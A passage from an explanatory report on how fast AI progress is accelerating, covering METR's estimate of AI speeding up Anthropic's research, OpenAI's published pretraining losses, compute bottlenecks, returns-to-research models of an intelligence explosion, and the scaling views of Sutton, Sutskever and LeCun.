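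That is a reasonable excuse. But if the main causes are secrets that would help a competitor, they are presumably specific methods, and outsiders would need to see them to judge whether AI or people came up with them.

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to make its progress look fast. Yet its public estimates had been lower than METR's. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, but METR has since concluded that the report "overall understates" the speed-up. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, and it estimated a speed-up of 1.5x or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the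 threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find much of a speed-up, which makes it less likely that they were biased toward finding one.

### What can the companies' own measures add?

Most of the other evidence on AI's role in research comes from the companies' own staff. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because making individuals faster isn't the same as making the company faster.

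A 12x speed-up for a person is consistent with a 1.6x speed-up for the company if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose AI makes 41% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 59 + 41/12, or about 62 days, which is 1.6x as fast. Even if AI did its 41% instantly, the other 59 days would remain, limiting the speed-up to about 1.7x. Waiting for training runs to finish is probably part of the work that AI can't shorten much.

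Earlier surveys had similar problems. Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card reported gains of around 4x, and respondents to a METR survey reported around 2x, but METR (2026) noted in July that both results came with strong warnings. In the Mythos Preview survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticized its use of another survey, which it found had too small a sample and too coarse questions to provide much evidence about risk.

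Counting code is one way to measure productivity without relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies researchers produce more than twice as much overall. For example, if research output grows as the cube root of the amount of code, because ideas, experiments and judgment also matter, then 8 times the code gives twice the output. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and in all of them output more than doubled.

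His result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may not hold because AI systems can easily produce long-winded code. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if researchers produce twice as much, models may not improve twice as fast, because the extra experiments may have to wait for chips.

In July, METR measured what AI can do for research without human help, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, though METR considers the figure very uncertain.

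Six AI models then worked on the already heavily optimized code, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People would have needed around $2,500 and $3,750 to achieve the same gains. METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people give equal value for money, was between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The contest's organizer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but many weren't very original.

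In July, AI working alone was slightly useful for cheap improvements and poor value for expensive ones. This is consistent with the Anthropic study, because Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and can discard its bad ideas early. Anthropic's unreleased models are also newer than any METR tried on the speedrun. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

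How far such a speed-up can feed on itself depends mainly on whether research can go faster without a matching increase in chips.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

On November 22, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, which are models after pretraining but before post-training. Unlike METR's study, the release gives the public actual measurements, though only of pretraining.

The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, then changed little until late 2025. It had fallen to about 0.76 by the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates to November 17, 2026. GPT-4 gave the right token a typical probability of 40%, and the newest models give it 47%. These probabilities are higher than the Chinchilla figures because the test text is computer code, which is easier to predict than prose.

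The drop in loss in 2026 looks less abrupt when GPT-4.5 is included, because some of it only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 in February 2025, before OpenAI went back to base models with higher losses, and Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5 only about equaled GPT-4.5. The loss still fell about four times as fast from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra (about 0.067 a year) as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (about 0.017 a year).

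The curve can't separate compute from software, but it does allow a rough estimate of how much effective compute must have grown, given a guess at the lowest loss that any model could reach on this code. OpenAI itself lists that unknown minimum among the measure's weaknesses, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 50 times as much compute. If the same holds for OpenAI's models, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would require:

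| Assumed lowest possible loss | Removable loss before and after | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.26 | 11x |
| 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.16 | 35x |
| 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.11 | 100x |

An 11-fold rise could come almost entirely from larger training runs, especially since OpenAI had kept its base models fairly small through 2025. A 100-fold rise in less than a year would be very hard to explain without much better methods or data. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of each model, which would have settled most of this question.

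In a footnote, OpenAI attributed the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI also said that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This explanation deserves some weight because OpenAI knows its own training runs, but the footnote has no numbers and doesn't separate research from compute.

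METR found that faster growth in training compute played no part in Anthropic's speedup and that AI was probably the main cause. OpenAI, by contrast, names compute as one of the main causes of its own speedup and automation as a minor one. Both could be true, as the companies had different chips, plans and starting points. But OpenAI's account means that its series can't be a second example of progress speeding up without faster growth in compute.

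### Could the fall in loss be an artifact?

Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. A small test set makes any one loss imprecise, but all the models are tested on the same text, so much of the random error cancels out when they are compared. A bigger danger is that newer models could predict this code better for reasons unrelated to general ability. For example, programmers reuse code, so later training data could contain newer versions of the same functions. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders can't rule it out because the test is private.

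Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). This makes it less likely that OpenAI's low losses come only from some peculiarity of its training data, unless Microsoft had similar data. But Microsoft announced the result itself, and it covers only one model.

OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is a more definite problem. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 900. A model with a loss of 0.91 per token under the old tokenizer has a total loss of 910 on the file. If a new model predicts the file equally well, its total loss is also 910, but its loss per token is 910/900, or 1.01, so it wrongly looks worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o was a bigger improvement on GPT-4 than the chart shows,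 and progress before 2026 was less flat. The switch can't explain the fall in 2026, which came almost two years later.

The most serious limitation is that pretraining loss misses everything that happens afterward. In his reply to OpenAI, Kaplan compared the published losses with scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
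| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points, while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored well below both reasoning models. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

He was arguing against OpenAI's proposal to base safety limits on loss, so he had reason to pick examples where loss is a poor measure of capability. His examples still show that pretraining and capability can progress at very different speeds. In 2024, capability improved faster than before while OpenAI's loss barely moved. In 2026, its loss fell several times faster than before, yet the public frontier kept rising at about 15 points a year. Gains from pretraining may have partly replaced gains from post-training that were getting harder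 to find. If so, OpenAI's steep curve reflects a change in where progress came from more than a change in its overall speed.

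## Could algorithms carry progress if compute growth slowed?

Developers have improved their methods and data while their supply of chips was also growing several-fold, so nobody has seen how fast software improves without that growth. This may soon matter in practice, because training compute can't grow 5x a year for much longer.

### How long can compute keep growing?

Power is one limit on compute growth. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* noted that companies had discussed building data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, which would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the largest run kept growing 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it would reach the bottom of that range in mid-2027 and the top in mid-2029. Spreading a run over several sites would let growth continue for longer.

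Epoch AI expects developers to find enough electricity. Its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates current trends to the end of the decade. According to the summary in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, scaling will probably continue until then, but frontier models will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Chip supply is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year. If the largest run grows 5x a year, its share of that capacity rises by half every year and more than fivefold in four years. Companies also need chips for users and experiments, so at some point the largest run can't grow faster than the total. Local opposition could also slow growth in total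 capacity. According to the same paper, it stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Text and memory are also a problem at this scale. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with 50 trillion parameters on 10¹⁵ tokens, about 700 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. The parameters would take up 50 terabytes at one byte each, so one copy of the model would occupy hundreds of today's chips. Developers can reuse text, generate more of it or put the compute into reinforcement learning, which needs good practice problems instead of more text. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pretraining text is a one-time gain, while AI systems could help produce new practice problems.

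### Research needs chips too

A shortage of chips would also slow software progress. An Epoch AI analysis found that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open model family.

Developers run so many experiments because small tests can give misleading results, as they did with multi-query attention. METR notes that a company might not know the result of a new pretraining method until it has spent millions of dollars on training.

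AI coding assistants use chips that could otherwise run experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though that share must have started at 1% or less.

Whether software progress could continue on a fixed number of chips therefore depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, it is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a company can make up for a lack of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer limits progress.

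A standard formula for combining the two, here with equal weights, is

research effort = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C is research compute and L is research labor, human or AI, each relative to its starting level. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(C × L). With compute fixed at its starting level, extra labor has these effects:

| Research labor | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
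|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 1,000x | 2.0x | 32x | 266x |
| Unlimited | 2x | unlimited | unlimited |

If σ is 0.5, a company with an infinite number of AI researchers would get only twice as much done.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. They had 27 data points, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave σ = 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

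In that model, a given amount of compute is equally useful however large frontier models become. But if researchers have to test their ideas in runs close to frontier size, each useful experiment takes more compute as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier-size experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

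Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-size experiments a company can run never changes, which is a poor basis for estimating how companies respond to the price of those experiments. They say this estimate "could be badly wrong". Epoch's 90/10 split implies nine times as much experimental compute as training compute, 27 times the ratio they used. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

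The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. They describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but this one changes the answer from substitutes to complements. Both later co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls the findings inconclusive and suggests randomly giving research teams different amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper version of this experiment would use AI labor.

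To get around the bottleneck, companies would have to learn more from small experiments. If a company could reliably predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size, it could test a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one frontier run. But if that ratio stayed fixed, the small runs would still have to grow along with the frontier, so the bottleneck would remain. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

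According to Josephson, Tom Davidson, who models automated AI research, argues that researchers can already extrapolate well from small experiments. Davidson's evidence is that algorithmic progress didn't slow as frontier runs grew and the world had enough compute for fewer of them. Josephson replies that "small" experiments have grown too, and that leading companies now run them on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. If he is right, past progress doesn't show what would happen if experiments stopped growing.

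### DeepSeek-V3 and the NanoGPT speedrun

DeepSeek trained its V3 model while American export controls limited its access to the best chips. V3's final training run took about an eleventh as many chip-hours as Llama 3.1 405B, on less powerful chips. Josephson attributes this efficiency to V3's mixture of experts, a form of attention that needs less memory, and mixed-precision training, which does part of the arithmetic with fewer digits. He adds that the most valuable of DeepSeek's methods work best at large scale, so a company with only a handful of chips might never have discovered how good they were.

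The chip-hours for the final run don't include the experiments that led to it. If DeepSeek divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, the whole project took ten times as much compute as the final run, or around 28 million chip-hours. DeepSeek was also catching up with models that already existed, so V3 is weak evidence about whether a company with a fixed supply of chips could keep setting records.

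The NanoGPT speedrun, a public training contest, keeps the hardware fixed. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a model, which originally had 124 million parameters, until its loss on a set of web text falls to 3.28. METR (2026) studied the first 77 records, which 36 people set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, or about 6.5x a year.

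That looks like very fast progress without any new hardware, but most of the ideas came from outside the contest. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, sorted the records by origin:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7x |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6x |

On a log scale, original inventions account for about one-seventh of the gain. The contestants had eight chips, but they borrowed ideas from a research field with vastly more. Their own inventions became more common as they caught up with the field, making up a third of the records after January 2025. An early one, an optimizer called Muon, was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

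The contest also rewards speed, whether or not a change reduces the arithmetic. For example, switching to a newly released library for the attention step gave a 30% speed-up. Two analyses that METR cites found that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year over the whole period since GPT-2 in 2019.

AI systems contributed to four of the 77 records, each time working with a person. The METR researcher thought none of the four ideas was deep, though they were similar to recent human ones. One AI system found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed or how much the people contributed.

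METR's later "expenditure horizon" study, in which AI models worked on the speedrun on their own, also shows how much research depends on compute. In most of the AI runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, even though each training run takes less than two minutes. METR thinks its setup was wasteful and that a better one could cut this cost substantially, but it doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the best speed-ups, which were only 1% and 1.5%. The Decoder compares these speed-ups with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest, and notes that the study didn't include the newest models at the time, such as Claude Opus 5.

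METR explains why a company would gain little by running the same AI again. If a model can find only certain kinds of improvement, the first run will find most of them and leave few for the next run. That would explain why AI working alone has been good value only on small budgets.

A contest this small can't show which ideas would help a frontier model, because it rewards tricks that help tiny models over methods whose benefits grow with scale. It also covers only pretraining, and its ideas take unusually little compute to test. Above all, the contestants are reaching a fixed, modest level of loss ever more quickly, which is weak evidence of how hard it would be to build a model more capable than any before it.

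### What the returns parameter means

Researchers summarize how well research pays off with a returns parameter, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r:

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Doubling efficiency again requires doubling the total effort so far if r = 1, and quadrupling it if r = 0.5. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the natural log of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the natural log of effort's. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been growing about threefold a year, which gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

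This makes it possible to estimate what would happen if compute stopped growing while people still did most of the research. One estimate in their paper puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose compute makes up the rest and σ is 1. If the number of researchers kept tripling every year with no new chips, research effort would grow by a factor of 3^(1/3), or about 1.4x, a year. With r = 1, software progress would eventually slow from 3x to 1.4x a year.

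The relationship that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found between effective compute and METR's time horizon turns this into a rate of progress:

| Growth in training compute | Software progress | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 3.4x a year | 7 months |
| None | 3.4x a year | 15 months |
| None | 1.4x a year | about 4 years |

People who say algorithms could take over from compute usually have the middle row in mind. It assumes that software would improve just as fast without new chips for experiments. The outcome in the last row would take time to arrive, because past effort would keep producing gains for a while. That row would be too pessimistic if AI did more of the research.

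Suppose instead that AI can do all of it. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so every doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
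| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

With r = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much work as the one before, but there are only twice as many researchers, so it takes twice as long. With r = 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r stayed at 2, efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months.

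That wouldn't happen, and the assumptions behind this result also matter well before that point. The calculation assumes that AI does every part of the work, that r never changes, that whatever reduces the compute needed for training reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers by the same factor, and that the extra researchers need no extra compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that if experiments and researchers are complements, there can be an explosion only if improvements make further improvements so much easier that human researchers alone could have caused one, a condition they find implausible.

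Time is another constraint. With r = 2, the fifteenth doubling would take about three days, which is less time than many training runs take. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each pass through the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, progress could still be faster than exponential.

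### How strong is the loop now?

Today's AI does only part of the research, so the strength of the loop also depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep speeding up even if staff and compute stopped growing. Their condition is

r × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of ln efficiency) > 1

They set r to 1 and estimate the last term at 6.5 from the relationship between compute and ECI scores. Each extra ECI point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

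To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and his coauthors note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up programming. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in the Mythos Preview survey. Spread over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point. At that rate, the loop would have about 60% of the strength it needs. The true figure is probably lower, because they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the average may understate the gain from the latest points.

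The 15% requirement depends on the assumption that software improves 3x a year. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10x, r would be about 2.1 and the requirement about 12%, so the loop would still fall short at the estimated 9%, but by less. The requirement would drop to 7% if each unit of ln efficiency were still worth 6.5 ECI points. But if compute grows 5x and software 10x, effective compute grows 50x a year, and the frontier ECI has risen only about 15 points a year, so each unit would be worth 3.8 points.

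METR estimates that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.6x as fast, which suggests a much weaker loop. Over the same 16 points, that is about 3% per point. The comparison is rough because overall progress includes gains from training compute, which AI assistance doesn't directly speed up, but 3% is only a fifth of 15%.

Naam makes a similar claim on the blog Noahpinion, where he writes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to automate its own research eventually but sees diminishing returns at every step. As evidence, he reports in a follow-up that OpenAI used 124 times as many AI tokens per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher.

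The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research, since AI could help people choose better ones. A shortage of chips at OpenAI could also explain the number, however good its AI researchers were. In that case compute would be the constraint, and smarter models would help only if they got more out of each experiment.

### Would a million AI researchers help?

In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Another model, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast at a given level of technology. Naam argues that real teams of AI agents do far worse. Adding agents can speed up work on many separate jobs, but in the clearest evidence he found on hard problems, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same gain as the last, or less. *Lossy self-improvement*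 similarly predicts that adding agents and compute will bring more repetition and waste.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Unlike a second factory making the same product, a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. More chips also won't shorten a chain of experiments in which each one depends on the last.

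At any given time, there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast this limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the workforce grows, the simple calculation with r still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

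Trammell is more optimistic than Naam and thinks automating research will probably still cause a technological explosion. AI researchers can share code and results instantly, and each one may also become smarter, which doesn't depend on how many there are. Today's copies of a model tend to have the same blind spots, but developers could train them to think differently from one another. Naam's evidence comes from current systems, so it can't rule this out. Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and seeing how large a group can get before its members start to duplicate each other's work.

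More researchers would still need to run experiments, but some models of automated research leave this out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for duplicated effort but explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training or experiments, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion apply only where compute isn't the constraint.

AI researchers have the best chance of getting around a chip shortage in areas where testing ideas takes little compute, as is often the case in post-training and in making models cheaper to run. Progress there could be very fast for a while. But if half of a model's training cost comes from steps that AI can improve, making those steps free would only halve the total. Likewise, code that already runs chips at 50% of their top speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts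 that end when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck.

Better AI also brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. This loop could keep compute growing for longer if the limit is money, but it would help much less if the limit is power or chip factories.

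## Do researchers think more scale will be enough?

The leading AI companies stopped relying on pretraining alone when they turned to reasoning models, and few researchers still argue that bigger pretraining runs alone will be enough. Researchers still disagree about a stronger claim, that language models can't reach human-level intelligence however developers train them. People often present evidence that pretraining alone won't be enough as if it proved this stronger claim.

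### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known historical argument for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching huge numbers of possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical systems that did far more computation. Computer vision researchers eventually replaced hand-designed features with neural networks.

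Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems because they plan as if their computing power were fixed. Adding knowledge then looks like the only way to improve. It does help at first, but it also complicates the system, which makes it harder to use the much larger amount of computation available a few years later.

"The Bitter Lesson" argues for general methods that improve with more computing power, such as search and learning, though people cite it in support of bigger models. Faster chips would not have won at Go without search and self-play. Sutton also wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Pretraining fits that description poorly because its data is mostly a record of what people have discovered. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems fits it better.

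His explanation also depends on computation getting exponentially cheaper, which accounts for only a small part of the growth in recent training runs. The price trend that Byrnes used, a 6x improvement in seven years, is about 1.3x a year, while frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year. Much of the difference came from companies spending more, and the essay doesn't imply that they can keep doing so.

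A system built around expert knowledge would count against the lesson if it kept its lead while general methods got far more compute. The closest example today is the training data that AI companies spend billions of dollars on, some of it written by experts. The expert-written data brings human knowledge back into the system through training rather than through the program's design.

### The scaling wall of late 2024

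In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a prominent advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". Many people concluded that making models bigger was no longer producing much improvement.

A month later, the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, called that premature. They thought GPT-4 and its competitors had already used most of the easily available data, so further scaling would need new ideas, such as training on YouTube videos themselves instead of transcripts. But nobody outside the companies knew which ideas had failed and which were still untried. They also saw several possible reasons why companies had not released the bigger models they had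 trained, such as technical problems during the runs or improvements too small to impress anyone.

GPT-4.5 fits both explanations. Its training had to span several clusters, and the model disappointed many users even though it was about as good as the scaling trend predicted. At OpenAI, at least, the wall seems to have been a modest, predictable gain when people had expected a larger one.

Narayanan and his coauthors were right not to say that model scaling was over. xAI soon trained Grok 3 with about 22 times GPT-4's compute, and in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply.

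Narayanan and colleagues were also right to expect quick gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. Reasoning models were poor agents at the time. On CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of research papers from their code, the best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 24% with OpenAI's o1-mini, under the same cost limit. They blamed prompts written for ordinary models and a lack of reinforcement learning with feedback from tools, and thought both would be fairly easy to fix. METR's time horizon, which depends on how well models carry out multi-step tasks, has since grown faster than before.

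Some researchers expected reasoning to help with math and code but not much with writing or translation. In Ho and Berg's data, reasoning did little for creative writing, as expected, but it helped on most other benchmarks. Benchmarks favor tasks with clear answers, though, so these results may overstate how broadly reasoning helps.

Their prediction that progress would become less predictable and depend more on algorithms than on hardware has held up less well. It fits o1, whose gains nobody could have derived from the earlier trend. But OpenAI then used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and the top score among public models has risen by a fairly steady 15 ECI points a year.

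They had a better argument against one use of compute, generating answers until a checker accepts one. In their own experiments, even a slightly imperfect checker could make performance peak after about ten attempts and then decline. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. About two-thirds of the accepted answers will be wrong no matter how many attempts the model makes, though a better checker would lower that share.

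The article also advised readers to stop deferring to people in the industry. Sutskever had a reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and a reason to play it down once he ran Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a startup with much less money than its rivals. The same caution applies to almost everyone else in this debate, because the critics of scaling are raising money for alternatives, and OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to pay for data centers.

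### Sutskever on what models fail to learn

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. (A year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling.) He said companies loved pretraining because a bigger run was a low-risk investment, whereas research might produce nothing. But the data is finite, and he doubted that another 100-fold increase in scale would transform everything.

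He thinks models are missing generalization. They need far more data than people do and still make mistakes that a 15-year-old would not. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student, who practices for 100 hours and also does very well, will probably have the better career. He suspects that companies make this worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to score well on.

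One reply is that people seem to learn quickly only because evolution prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement but not for math and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He concludes that people have a better learning algorithm. He says he has ideas about what it is but won't discuss them publicly.

The results since then give him some support. On WeirdML V2, whose format differs from what recent training has focused on, progress did not noticeably speed up when reasoning models arrived. None of the six models that Hong tried on real office work met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. But his claim that current methods will "peter out" is hard to test, because he expects them to keep improving for a while and thinks companies could earn enormous revenue even after they stall. He expects a system that learns as well as a person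 in 5 to 20 years. The clearest evidence against him would be a model built with today's methods and more compute that learned an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a new employee.

He still thinks compute helps a great deal in building the best possible system, especially when every company uses the same approach, but he thinks finding a new approach takes much less of it. The researchers who built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, used two GPUs. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64.

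Patel asked how SSI could tell which of 50 promising ideas was the next Transformer without testing them all at large scale. Sutskever answered that researchers don't need the largest scale to show that a truly different idea works. Gundlach's experiments partly support this, since the Transformer already had a 6.3x advantage over the LSTM in tiny training runs. Multi-query attention supports Patel's concern, because it looked nearly useless until models grew. Small experiments might therefore be enough to find a very big idea but miss many valuable smaller ones.

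### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, makes the stronger claim. According to Brown University (2026), he told an audience there that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the belief that language models would reach human-level intelligence, and called that belief "complete BS". He still agrees in Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, that there is a market for language models, and The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are becoming really good at writing code.

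He thinks language models lack a world model, which predicts how an action would change the world. An agent with a good world model can plan by predicting where several possible actions would lead and choosing the one that gets it closest to its goal.

LeCun thinks predicting the next token is the wrong way to build a world model. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited. A video has far too many possible next frames for this, and most of the differences between them don't matter. For example, a driver can't predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind and doesn't need to. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), converts its input into a description that leaves out unnecessary detail, then predicts the next description instead of the next image.

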